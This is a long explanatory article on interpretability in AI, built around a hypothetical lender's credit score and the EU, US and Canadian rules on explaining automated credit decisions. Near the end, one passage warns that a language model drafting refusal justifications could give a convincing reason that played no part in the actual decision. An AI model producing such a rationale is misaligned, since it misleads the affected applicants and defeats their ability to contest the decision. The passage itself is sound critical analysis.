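# Interpretability as a requirement of responsible AI: what it demands and how to meet it

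## Why responsible AI asks for interpretability

Interpretability, in artificial intelligence (AI), is the degree to which a person can understand how a model works or what its output means. Responsible AI is a loose name for efforts by governments, companies and professional bodies to keep AI systems safe, fair and accountable to the people they affect. Many lists of principles for responsible AI include interpretability, often without defining it. A model that its engineers understand easily may make no sense to a doctor or a borrower, so anyone who has to meet the requirement, or check that it has been met, needs to know what must be understood and by whom.

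### Models, training and black boxes

A model here is a procedure that takes in facts about a case, called input features, and returns an output, usually a prediction or a score. For example, a hypothetical lender scores loan applicants. Every applicant starts at 50 points. An applicant who has missed no payment in the past two years gains 20, one whose debt exceeds 40% of income loses 15, and each full year at the same address adds 1, up to a limit of 10. The lender approves applicants with at least 60 points. Someone with a missed payment, high debt and four years at the same address gets 50 − 15 + 4 = 39, so the lender refuses the loan.

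The features here are the payment record, the ratio of debt to income and the years at the address. The numbers that turn them into a score (the 50, the 20, the 15, the 40% line and so on) are the model's parameters. Staff at the lender could have chosen these by judgement. In machine learning, a computer sets them through a process called training. A program goes through records of past cases with known outcomes, such as old loans that customers did or did not repay, and adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs closely fit those outcomes. Developers normally hold back some of the records from training, called the test set, and use them to measure how well the finished model predicts outcomes.

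Anyone with a pencil can work out the lender's entire policy from its parameters:

| Missed payment in two years? | Debt above 40% of income? | Possible scores | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 70 to 80 | Always approve |
| No | Yes | 55 to 65 | Approve from five years at the address |
| Yes | No | 50 to 60 | Approve only from ten years at the address |
| Yes | Yes | 35 to 45 | Always refuse |

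This makes the score a directly readable model, one simple enough to understand from its own form. The lender is considering replacing it with an ensemble of 500 decision trees. A decision tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the features (is debt above 31% of income?), and each path through it ends in a prediction. The ensemble combines the 500 predictions into one. A person could read any single tree, but if each tree has thirty questions, the ensemble has 15,000, with thresholds that the training program chose, and nobody can reduce them to a four-line table. Neural networks, which pass the features through layer after layer of multiplication and addition, can have far more parameters than that, and most of them have no obvious meaning on their own.

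People usually mean models like these when they say "black box." Rich Caruana, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, applied the term to neural networks and to the two common kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and boosted trees. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) observed that these models are often very accurate but hard to understand.

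A model can also be a black box because it is secret. *Interpretability and Explainability* (Marcinkevičs and Vogt, 2020) defines a black box as a model that people cannot comprehend or that its owner keeps proprietary. By that definition, the lender's points score would be a black box to applicants as long as the lender hid it, even though the arithmetic is simple. *Statement on Principles for Responsible Algorithmic Systems* (Baeza-Yates and Matthews, 2022) lists several reasons for owners to hide things, including the cost of disclosure, trade secrets, privacy and the fear that people will game the system. Publishing a model ends the secrecy but does not make the model less complex. If the lender published all 500 trees, applicants would still not understand how the model reached its decisions.

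### How interpretability became a principle

In the 1970s MYCIN, a research system for diagnosing blood infections, could list the rules that had led to a diagnosis because people had written those rules by hand. Trained models came with no such list, and by about 2016 they were helping to decide who got credit, which job applications went forward and which defendants stayed in detention. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes politicians, journalists and researchers who wanted interpretations so that they could check such decisions against ethical standards. Researchers were also debating whether the European Union's new data protection rules gave people a "right to explanation". Lipton's main complaint was that researchers kept calling their models interpretable without saying what they meant.

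In September 2016, a group of large technology companies launched the Partnership on AI with eight tenets. In the seventh of these *Tenets*, the members call it important that AI systems be "understandable and interpretable by people, for purposes of explaining the technology". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft gave a reason in an interview for Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI* (2016). A doctor might want to know why a system had flagged one patient and not another as likely to return to hospital, and Horvitz judged that techniques for explaining such conclusions lagged far behind those for reaching them.

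Computer scientists also drew up lists of principles. In January 2017 the US policy council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society, published seven, according to ACM's *Influential Computing Researchers and Practitioners Announce Steps to Prevent Algorithmic Bias* (2017). Explanation is fourth in the list printed in the society's magazine, Communications of the ACM. Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, a group of thirteen researchers from universities and companies, asked for more detail in *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms*, an undated document from the same debate. They want developers to explain decisions to users in non-technical terms, and to consider at the design stage whether a directly interpretable model would be enough. They say they deliberately left some terms under-specified so that the principles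 would fit many settings. That is a sensible way to write principles, but it leaves the hard work of defining those terms to whoever applies them.

Governments followed in 2019. In April, an expert group working for the European Commission presented *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), with seven requirements, after more than 500 comments on a first draft. The guidelines list "explicability" as one of four ethical principles, alongside respect for human autonomy, fairness and prevention of harm, according to the extract in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU High-Level Expert Group on AI calls for transparency & non-discrimination* (2019). The group conceded that developers cannot always explain why a model gave a particular output. For those cases, it suggested other measures, such as keeping the system traceable and open to audit.

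In May 2019 the countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) adopted the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence*, which they describe as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. Its third principle is titled "transparency and explainability". Transparency ordinarily means that information about a system is available, whether or not anyone understands it, while explainability means that it is possible to explain how an output came about. Under the 2019 text, those who build and run AI systems should enable the people affected to understand the outcome, and enable anyone adversely affected to challenge it using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. The OECD loosened this in May 2024. Plain information is now due only "where feasible and useful", and the information supporting a challenge no longer has to be plain.

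Within a few years, the demand had gone by four or five names. The ACM's 2022 statement brought back the original name. In it, Baeza-Yates and Matthews use "interpretability" for information about the procedures a system follows and "explainability" for information about its particular decisions, but many other writers treat the two words as synonyms. A developer who meets the requirements in one of these texts cannot assume that the same work will satisfy another.

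### What accuracy leaves out

Lipton observes that the usual measures of performance need only a model's predictions and the true outcomes, so anyone can compute them for any model, interpretable or not. If people still ask for an interpretation when a model scores well, they must want something that these measures do not capture. Lipton concludes that the demand for interpretability arises from a mismatch between what training and testing measure and what matters once the model is in use.

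The mismatch can arise in several ways. Sometimes nobody can write the real goal as a formula. An employer, for example, wants a hiring model to find productive staff legally and ethically, but can easily measure only productivity. Sometimes the world changes after training, as when a shop adds new products. And sometimes using the model changes the outcome it predicts.

The standard example of the last kind comes from a mid-1990s project on the cost of health care, which Caruana, Lou and colleagues describe in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. Neural networks did best. On one set of records they scored 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, a much simpler method that adds up weighted features and converts the total into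 a probability. On another set the gap was only about 0.02. The score is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random one who survived, so guessing would score 0.5.

The team was also trying a less accurate method that produced if-then rules. One rule was that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of dying. The doctors on the project thought the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other patients. The rule was correct about past patients, but a hospital that used it to decide whom to send home would have withdrawn the treatment that had lowered asthmatic patients' risk.

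The test set could not have exposed this error, because its patients had received the same care as the patients in the training records. A model therefore scored higher on the test set if it treated asthma as protective.

The researchers chose logistic regression over the networks for use on patients. They knew how to repair the asthma problem in a network, for instance by retraining it without the asthmatic patients, but they could not find out which other patterns of the same sort it had learned. Perhaps pregnant women had also received especially vigorous treatment, and the network would have recommended sending them home. The logistic regression had learned the asthma pattern too, but as a single visible weight that anyone could change.

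The claim that the network rated asthma as protective is an inference, because nobody ever looked inside it. The inference is well supported, since two other methods found the pattern in the same data. Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a modern readable model on records of 14,199 of the patients. It also rated asthma as protective, along with chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, and they suspect that all three results have the same cause. In the 1990s, the team had caught the asthma error by reading a rule-based system, but they missed at least one similar error because, as Caruana later pointed out, that system had not revealed the problem with chest pain.

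The researchers' caution meant accepting lower accuracy on the test set, and a less accurate model also misjudges patients. Lipton warns against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institution's distrust of new methods. That objection is weaker in this case because part of the network's lead may have come from patterns that would have failed as soon as hospitals acted on them. Nobody could tell from the test set alone how large that part was.

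Caruana also concludes that whether a model is right depends on how people use it, which matters for any attempt to certify a model without a specific use in mind. An insurer forecasting how many patients will die under existing care should keep the asthma pattern because it improves the forecast, but a hospital using the same model to decide whom to admit should remove it.

### When nobody can state the whole problem

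Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, reach a similar position by a different argument. They trace the need for interpretability to incompleteness, which means that the people who set the task cannot put everything they care about into a form that a computer can optimise or a tester can check. They distinguish this from uncertainty. Engineers can quantify the error in an estimate of a missile's position and reason with it, whereas incompleteness leaves an error of unknown size where nobody thought to look.

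One of their examples is safety testing, which can't be complete because no one can list every situation in which a complex system might fail. Another is a clinical system that aims to lower cholesterol but ignores whether patients will keep taking the drug. Two well-defined goals, such as privacy and accurate prediction, may also conflict in ways that people have to settle case by case. A lender may want a fair model for approving loans but be unable to say exactly what fairness requires, and even if the lender protects the groups it has thought of, the model may have other biases. In all these cases, an explanation gives people a chance to notice what the specification left out.

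Responsible AI does not always require interpretability. If someone can state a requirement precisely, testers can check it directly. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that research on fairness and privacy advanced quickly once people had formal definitions, with no need for interpretability. They also name systems that can do without it altogether: ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance. They exempt a system if an unacceptable result has no significant consequences, or if people have studied the problem so well, and tested the system so thoroughly in real use, that they trust it despite its imperfections. Collision avoidance can qualify only on the second ground, since a failure could kill hundreds of people, so high stakes alone do not create a need for interpretability in their account.

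Whether a system is exempt from the interpretability requirement depends more on its use than on the type of software. An ad server that picks which shoes to show someone is harmless enough to exempt. One that picks who sees job advertisements affects people's livelihoods, so it would be hard to exempt on the same ground.

### The lender's choice

The lender can claim neither exemption for its 500-tree ensemble, because a refused loan matters to the applicant and the ensemble has no track record. The points score is easier to check for fairness. Everyone can see that it rewards years at the same address, so a critic can ask whether that puts young people or recent immigrants at a disadvantage. The ensemble might penalise the same people through thousands of small thresholds, none of which looks suspicious by itself.

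However, openness can also help applicants game the score, because those who know the lender's points can look for ways to gain them without becoming better able to repay. Lipton reports that FICO, the American credit-scoring company, chose logistic regression partly because people can interpret it, and that borrowers do improve their ratings this way, for example by asking for a higher credit limit without spending more.

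Suppose the ensemble beats the points score on the lender's test set, and the lender has always followed the score when deciding whom to lend to. The lender knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. Every borrower in its records with a missed payment therefore also had low debt and at least ten years at the same address, because the lender rejected everyone else with a missed payment under the score. The borrowers it accepted may repay as reliably as anyone. The training program has no other borrowers with missed payments to learn from, so for an applicant with a missed payment and high debt, such as the one who scored 39, the ensemble's prediction would rest on people in different circumstances. The test set comes from the same records, so it has no similar borrowers against whom to check that prediction.

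## What laws and standards require

Suppose the lender refuses the applicant who scored 39, and the applicant asks why. In the European Union (EU), three laws affect how the lender must answer, and their requirements differ slightly. The lender may also have to give information to its own loan officers and to inspectors, but much of that information would be of little use to the applicant.

### The EU AI Act

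The AI Act, a 2024 EU regulation, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including sorting job applications and assessing individuals' creditworthiness. The Act divides duties between providers and deployers. A provider develops a system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system. A lender that builds a credit-scoring system for its own use is both a provider and a deployer.

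Article 13 of the AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output" and use it appropriately (quoted from *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026, a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke). Providers must also supply instructions that deployers can understand, covering the system's purpose, its accuracy and the known circumstances that could make it dangerous or less accurate. "Where applicable", the instructions must also cover the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output. This qualifier suggests that a system without any explanation feature can still comply if deployers can interpret its output in some other way.

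Article 14 concerns the people who oversee a system while it is in use. Under point 4(c), the provider must deliver the system in a way that lets overseers "correctly interpret" its output, taking into account the interpretation tools available. A loan officer who mistakes a score of 39 for a 39% chance of repayment has not interpreted the output correctly. Overseers must also be able to override the output and stay alert to their own tendency to over-rely on it. These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". Neither article requires anyone to understand how the model works inside, but overseers need to understand an output well enough to know when to reject it.

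The EU AI Act does not specify how well deployers must be able to interpret a system. Article 3 defines more than sixty terms, but not "interpret" or "explanation". Article 9, on risk management, comes closest to setting a standard. It requires providers, when reducing the risks of using a system, to consider the technical knowledge, experience, education and training they can expect of the deployer. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), who interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about Articles 13 and 14, observe that the Act offers little technical guidance and leaves the obligations unclear.

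Before a high-risk system goes on the market, the provider must also write separate technical documentation that lets authorities, and the outside bodies that certify some systems, judge whether it complies. Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain. Point 2(b) covers the general logic of the system and its algorithms, the main design choices and the reasons for them, what the system optimises for, and the relevance of its different parameters. Point 2(e) covers the oversight measures required by Article 14, including the technical measures that deployers need to interpret outputs. Because point 2(b) is about the design, the lender could write much of this for its 500 trees without explaining any individual refusal. It would be harder to state the relevance of the ensemble's thousands of parameters.

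Only Article 86 gives a right to people affected by a decision. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) quotes it in full. The right applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure, and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The person can then demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision.

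*The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* (2022), later revised to cover the Act, objects to this design because people ask for an explanation to find out what the AI did to them, yet must already know that it affected them to qualify for one. The objection has some force, but two provisions weaken it. Under Article 86, it is enough that the person believes they were harmed, and Article 26 requires deployers of Annex III systems that make or assist decisions about people to tell them so. There is no case law on Article 86 yet, so it is unclear how courts will treat it. *The Right to Explanation* (2025) finds structural weaknesses in the article, particularly in how it would be enforced.

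None of this binds lenders today. The high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, which moved the date to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk systems that fall under EU product legislation. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), another law firm's guide, adds that a system that reaches the EU market before the December 2027 date comes under the requirements only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nobody modifies them. In practice, the right in Article 86 follows the same high-risk timetable, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

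### The GDPR and the Dun & Bradstreet case

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018. Its Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects. A person subject to such a decision can ask the controller, the body that decides how and why to process their data, for "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the consequences. For years scholars disagreed about whether this gave people a right to have their own decision explained. Only recital 71 mentions an explanation of the decision, and recitals are not binding by themselves.

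A dispute over a phone contract settled the matter. An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, called CK in the court papers, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment had found her finances insufficient. The assessment came from Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells them. CK's credit score was good, which made the refusal harder to understand.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic. Dun & Bradstreet went to court, arguing that a trade secret excused it from adding to what it had already told her. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment in case C-203/22, the company had disclosed a score and stated that it had given certain socio-demographic data about CK "equal weighting". In October 2019 an Austrian federal court held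 that this did not let her understand how the score had come about. The ruling became final, but Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing more. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, refused to do so, saying the company had already done enough.

CK sued again, and now a Viennese court had to work out exactly what the company should hand over. It appointed an expert, who drew up a minimum list:

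- the personal data that went into each factor, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted Dun & Bradstreet to give CK a list of scores it had produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so she could check whether the information was accurate. The Viennese court referred the questions to the Court of Justice in 2022.

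The European Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that CK could require the company to explain, in a concise and intelligible form, "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result (quoted in datenschutz-notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*). According to the court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the person must be able to understand which of their data the controller used, and how. The judges suggested that it might be appropriate to tell the person how far different data would have changed the result, which researchers call a counterfactual explanation.

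The GDPR requires information in plain, concise and intelligible language, so communicating the algorithm is not enough by itself. A phone customer may not understand a formula that satisfies a statistician. This requirement matters less for the lender's points score, since the whole algorithm fits in three sentences, but it rules out the easiest response for the ensemble, which would be to send the applicant a file containing 500 trees.

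With the formula and values on the expert's list, CK or someone helping her could have recomputed the score and caught an error. The plain-language account of the procedure that the court's test calls for is easier to follow but harder to check. Earlier rulings in several countries also did not let people recalculate their scores. Górski reports that an Amsterdam appeal court and an Austrian court required companies to disclose only aggregate weights, or how much each factor counts across all cases. That now looks like too little, because an average over all customers does not show how a company used one customer's data.

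Trade secrets no longer automatically exempt a company from giving an explanation. Austrian law had, as a rule, denied people access to their data where it would compromise a business or trade secret, but the judges held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion. A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a secret, or other people's data, must show the material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see.

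When one company produces a credit score and another refuses the customer, it can be unclear which of them has to explain the decision. The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023 in *Case C-634/21 OQ v Land Hessen (CJEU)*, which concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. The agency used algorithms to produce the score but did not itself grant or refuse credit. The court held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Without that ruling, the lender could say that a person had made the decision, and the agency could say that it had decided nothing. Piernot notes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that must explain a decision still often lacks the evidence to do so.

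### The Consumer Credit Directive

Since 20 November 2026, borrowers have had a more specific right under Article 18(8) of the new Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, which member states had until November 2025 to write into national law. If a creditor's assessment of a consumer involves automated processing of personal data, the consumer can ask for human intervention. The creditor must then give a clear and comprehensible explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its significance and effects on the decision. The consumer can also give their own view and ask the creditor to review both the assessment and the decision.

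Under the GDPR, a lender can argue that Article 15(1)(h) does not apply because a loan officer made the real decision. The SCHUFA judgment narrowed that argument but did not eliminate it. Górski points out that the argument fails under the directive, because the word "involves" means automated processing need only play a part.

Górski also concludes that Article 86 of the AI Act will not apply to credit scoring at all, since it applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. That is probably correct for most consumer loans, but Article 86 is excluded only "to the extent" that another law provides that right. *The Causal Case Against Algorithmic Discrimination* argues that a GDPR explanation should uncover the logic of the system, while an Article 86 explanation should reveal why a human relied on its output. If a court accepted that distinction, a borrower might still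 benefit from Article 86. People whose loans fall outside the directive, such as those with mortgages, might also benefit.

The directive defines the scope of the explanation more clearly than its content. Górski lists what "logic" could mean, ranging from a notice that the creditor used AI, to the effect of each input on the particular result, to the full mathematics. The directive uses almost the same words as the GDPR, so the Dun & Bradstreet judgment is the obvious guide, though the Court of Justice has not yet applied it to the directive.

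### The United States and Canada

American lenders have had to give reasons for much longer. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 and Regulation B, which implements it, a creditor that refuses credit must either state the specific reasons or tell the applicant of the right to ask for them. The statement must give the principal reasons, and citing internal policies or a failure to reach a qualifying score is not enough. If the creditor used a scoring system, the reasons must be factors that the system scored, and the creditor must include every factor that was a principal reason. According to the official commentary on the regulation, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

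The duty is more definite than its European counterparts but requires much less. A creditor can meet it with a few phrases, and the regulation's sample form supplies some, such as "length of residence". The creditor need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so an applicant who reads "length of residence" does not learn how many years would have been enough.

In 2022 and 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency in charge of Regulation B, issued circulars saying that lenders must give specific reasons even when their model is too complex for them to tell which factors mattered. It withdrew this guidance on 12 May 2025, but *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that the statutory duty to give specific reasons survived the withdrawal. The United States has no general right to an explanation of automated decisions, though some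 states are going further. In May 2026 Colorado re-enacted a law that will require explanations of consequential decisions from 1 January 2027.

Canada's federal regulator of banks and insurers, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, treats explainability as a matter of financial risk. Its Guideline E-23 on model risk management, published in September 2025 and effective 1 May 2027, covers all kinds of models, including machine learning. Institutions should keep track of their models, rate the risk of each, and match the depth of their review, documentation and monitoring to that rating. Explainability is one of the factors they should consider. The explanations are meant for the institution's own reviewers and managers, and ultimately the regulator. A refused customer cannot use the guideline to demand anything, so it is closer to Annex IV of the AI Act than to the American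 duty. A model could pass a thorough E-23 review because the bank's statisticians understand it, even if no customer would understand it.

### An international specification

Companies that want more technical detail than these laws contain may turn to ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC. It describes methods for making machine-learning models and AI systems explainable, and advises which ones suit the aims of different stakeholders, including developers, policymakers and end users, at each stage of a system's life. The US standards agency, NIST, has its own definitions of explainability and interpretability, so a company that cites both sources should check that it uses the terms consistently.

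"TS" stands for technical specification, a document that ISO issues when a subject is still developing or experts do not yet agree enough for a full international standard. Its use is voluntary. TS 6254 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act, meaning a European standard that the European Commission has requested and then listed in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a harmonised standard can presume that its system meets the requirements the standard covers. Orrick attributes the AI Act's delay partly to difficulty with technical standards. For now, a provider can use TS 6254 to organise its choices and show that they were reasonable, but cannot use it to prove that it has met Article 13.

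### Whether compliant explanations help anyone

A lender's explanation could pass legal review and still confuse the applicant. The most direct test of this is a small study, *The explanation dialogues* (State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues, 2025). The researchers showed experts in AI and law several explanations of an automated credit decision and asked whether they met the GDPR. Some were feature attributions, which give each input a positive or negative share of the result, and others were contrastive examples, which describe a similar applicant who got a different answer. The researchers collected nine valid questionnaires and carried out six interviews. Participants found the explanations hard to understand and lacking in information, and the researchers could not say that any of the methods complied with the GDPR. Participants cared most about whether an explanation would help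 someone exercise their rights.

If people who work on AI and law struggle with these explanations, ordinary borrowers probably would too, though the study did not test any borrowers. Nine hand-picked experts are also too few to support a general verdict on the methods. More importantly, the study tested particular presentations, and some of its recommendations to developers are about which explanation to choose, what to include and how to present it. A lender could show the same attribution as a chart of decimals or as a sentence about a missed payment. The study is good evidence against sending borrowers the raw output of an explanation tool, but not against explaining decisions to them.

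Górski goes further and calls technical explanations in consumer cases a "regulatory fiction", meaning compliance on paper without any real effect. Górski argues that developers devised explanation methods to debug their own models, and that this is still what the methods are good for. In earlier work by Górski and colleagues, lawyers who saw such outputs were unsure how to interpret them, and tax lawyers found them quite unlike the arguments they normally work with. Banks tend to choose simpler models that their own specialists can read, and they use that readability more to improve the model than to inform customers. Aggregate numbers can also mislead, because income may carry half the weight in a model overall while credit history decides a particular case.

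Górski's remedy is to add justification to explanation. We expect a judge to justify a ruling with the facts, the relevant law, and an argument that connects them to the result, rather than describe their brain activity or mood during the trial. A Polish court that relies on an expert witness can't justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert decided the matter. Górski thinks a bank that relies on a score should likewise have to explain its decision by reference to the customer's circumstances, the contract and the law.

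But a justification can be sound and have nothing to do with why the lender refused. The lender might tell our applicant that the law requires it to lend responsibly and that a person with heavy debts and a recent missed payment is at risk of taking on too much. That reason is respectable, but it conceals that the score rewards years at the same address, which a recent immigrant might want to challenge. The Dun & Bradstreet test guards against this because it requires the lender to explain the procedure "actually applied". Górski would keep the technical explanation alongside the justification, so the disagreement is partly about emphasis.

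Górski also suggests that language models could draft the justifications, supported by a layer of logical rules. That would make the problem worse, because a language model can produce a convincing reason for a refusal even if that reason played no part in the decision, and the applicant has no way to tell.

The counterfactuals that the Court of Justice suggested have limits too. Huang (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, asks whether they give people enough information to demand that a decision be revoked, rather than just to do better next time. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that they would have got the loan with no missed payment and lower debts. The applicant can now spot if the missed payment is a clerical error, but they learn nothing about the points for years at an address. Huang sketches a "multi-shot" approach, in which people could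 test a limited number of changes they choose themselves.

A third criticism is that academic papers mostly fail to connect explainable AI with the law. Benjamin Fresz, Elena Dubovitskaya and Marco Huber reached this conclusion after reviewing the literature that attempts it, according to a blog post, SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026). If that is right, a company can't assume that a method complies with the law because a paper says it does. Some methods could still comply, and some researchers do start from the legal text. In *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (2024), Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues had already derived requirements for explanation methods from several fields of law, including data protection, fiduciary duties and product liability. *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements* (2026) describes a similar exercise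 for the AI Act. A legal expert on the team sorted the Act's demands by who receives an explanation and what it covers. The team then translated those demands into properties such as faithfulness (whether an explanation matches what the model computes) and robustness, and ranked methods by them. Such a ranking can narrow the choice of method, but it can't show that a particular borrower will understand the result.

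### What the lender owes the applicant

| Duty | Who owes it | Reader | Object | Form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 13 | Provider | Deployer | The system's output | Transparent design and clear instructions |
| AI Act, Article 14(4)(c) | Provider | Staff who oversee the system | The correct meaning of the output | A system they can oversee, with any interpretation tools |
| AI Act, Annex IV, 2(b) and 2(e) | Provider | Authorities and certifying bodies | Logic, design choices and oversight measures | Technical documentation |
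| AI Act, Article 86 | Deployer | Affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision | Clear and meaningful explanation |
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | Controller | Person subject to an automated decision | Procedure and principles actually applied to their data | Concise, plain explanation on request |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Creditor | Consumer | Logic, risks, significance and effects of the processing | Clear explanation on request, with a right to a review |
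| US Regulation B | Creditor | Refused applicant | Principal reasons | Short, specific statement |
| Canada, Guideline E-23 | Bank or insurer | Its own reviewers and the regulator | The model and its risks | Internal documentation and review |

Suppose the lender is in the EU, uses the points score and refuses the applicant automatically. The GDPR and the Consumer Credit Directive both apply today. The lender could write something like this:

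> You scored 39 points, and we lend to people who score at least 60. Everyone starts with 50. You missed a payment in the past two years, so you did not get the 20 points we give for having no missed payments in that time. We took off 15 because your debts are above 40% of your income, and added 4 for your four years at your address. You would have scored 59 without the missed payment, or 54 if only your debts had been at or below 40% of your income. With both changes, you would have scored 74.

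The letter shows which data the lender used and how, and gives the applicant something to dispute. The choice of counterfactual matters because no single change would have been enough, so a lender that looked only for single changes would have found nothing to suggest. The lender could usefully add that an applicant who misses no more payments and stays at the same address will reach 60 within two years, even with the same level of debt, if the rules don't change. To satisfy the directive fully, the lender would also have to describe the risks of the automated processing and offer a review by a person.

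In the United States, a lender might meet the requirement by giving the applicant three short reasons for refusing credit: a recent missed payment, high debt relative to income, and length of residence. In Canada, E-23 would not require the lender to give the applicant any reasons.

If the lender switches to the ensemble, it still owes the applicant the same explanation but can no longer get it directly from the model. It would need a separate method to find out which data mattered and what would have changed the result, and the explanation would have to match how the 500 trees actually produced that result. From 2 December 2027, the AI Act's duties to staff and inspectors could also apply, unless the ensemble was already on the market and nobody has substantially modified it. Those duties would probably not have applied to the points score if staff had set the points by hand, because the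 Act's recitals exclude systems that only follow rules written by people.

Because of the gap in the lender's records, the ensemble has learned from no borrowers like this applicant. Article 13 would require the instructions for the lender's staff to mention that gap as a known circumstance that affects accuracy. The applicant's best claim to be told about it rests on the word "risks" in Article 18(8) of the directive, and no court has yet ruled on how much that word covers.

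## Stating the purpose and choosing the sense

Suppose the lender's board approves the switch to the ensemble on condition that "the system must be interpretable". Nobody could say afterwards whether the lender had met that condition, because the wording supports more than one reading. One auditor might accept a chart of the most important features, while another might insist on working through a refusal by hand. Lipton wants anyone who makes a claim about interpretability to specify a definition first. To choose a definition, the lender has to decide why it wants to understand the system.

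### Writing a claim that someone can check

Before a dangerous machine goes into use, safety engineers write a safety case, a structured argument that links each claim about the machine to evidence. *An Assurance Case Pattern for the Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ward and Habli, 2020) offers a template for making such a case about a model's interpretability. Its main claim is that the model is "sufficiently interpretable in the intended context". The engineer has to replace the vague words, specifying a particular kind of understanding for "interpretable" and a time, setting and audience for "context". The engineer must then show that the chosen method gives that kind of understanding and matches what the model really does, and that the right people get the result in a form they can follow.

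Ward and Habli's worked example is a DeepMind system that diagnoses eye disease from retinal scans. One neural network turns the scan into a map of the tissues in the eye, and a second turns the map into a diagnosis and a referral. Clinicians normally work in the same order, so they can compare the map with the scan to judge whether the first network identified the tissues correctly. Ward and Habli claim only that retinal clinicians can follow the system's logic at the time of each diagnosis, not that anyone understands either network. That claim is narrow enough to check, but if the map is right and the diagnosis is wrong, the clinician has nothing further to examine.

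The purpose determines which claim to write. Ward's *Interpretability requirements*, a guidance page from the University of York, contrasts a project that must explain accidents afterwards, for legal reasons, with one for which no accident is acceptable. An account of a single event would serve the first project, but the second needs people who can predict what the model will do.

McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, sort purposes more finely, by whether people need to understand a single prediction or the whole model, and when. Someone who wants to challenge a prediction needs an explanation of it afterwards, whereas an expert deciding whether to act on one needs the explanation immediately. They based these categories on their own work with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for empirical studies to confirm them, so the list is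 best used as a starting point.

The lender has at least three purposes: to find errors before they cost money, to let refused applicants contest decisions, and to check that it is not discriminating. A medical researcher might study a model to learn about a disease, and a hospital might want assurance that a model will not injure patients. No single kind of understanding serves all five purposes.

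### Four senses, each with a test

Lipton separates understanding how a model works from getting useful information out of it afterwards. Lipton calls the first transparency, using the word more narrowly than usual, and divides it into three senses: simulatability, decomposability and algorithmic transparency. The fourth sense of interpretability is post-hoc explanation, where a separate method produces an account of the model's output after training.

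A model is simulatable if a person can work through every calculation from the inputs and parameters to the output in reasonable time. You can test this by giving someone the model and a few cases, setting a time limit, and comparing their answers with the model's. The points score passes easily, since it takes at most three adjustments to the starting 50 and a comparison with 60.

For the ensemble, the answer depends on whether we count all its questions or only those used for one applicant. Lipton points out that a decision tree can be large even though any one case follows a short path through it. An evenly balanced tree with thirty questions uses only about five for each applicant. The ensemble contains 15,000 questions, but a single application involves about 2,500. At five seconds a question, a person would need about three and a half hours to work through them, and would still have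 to combine 500 predictions.

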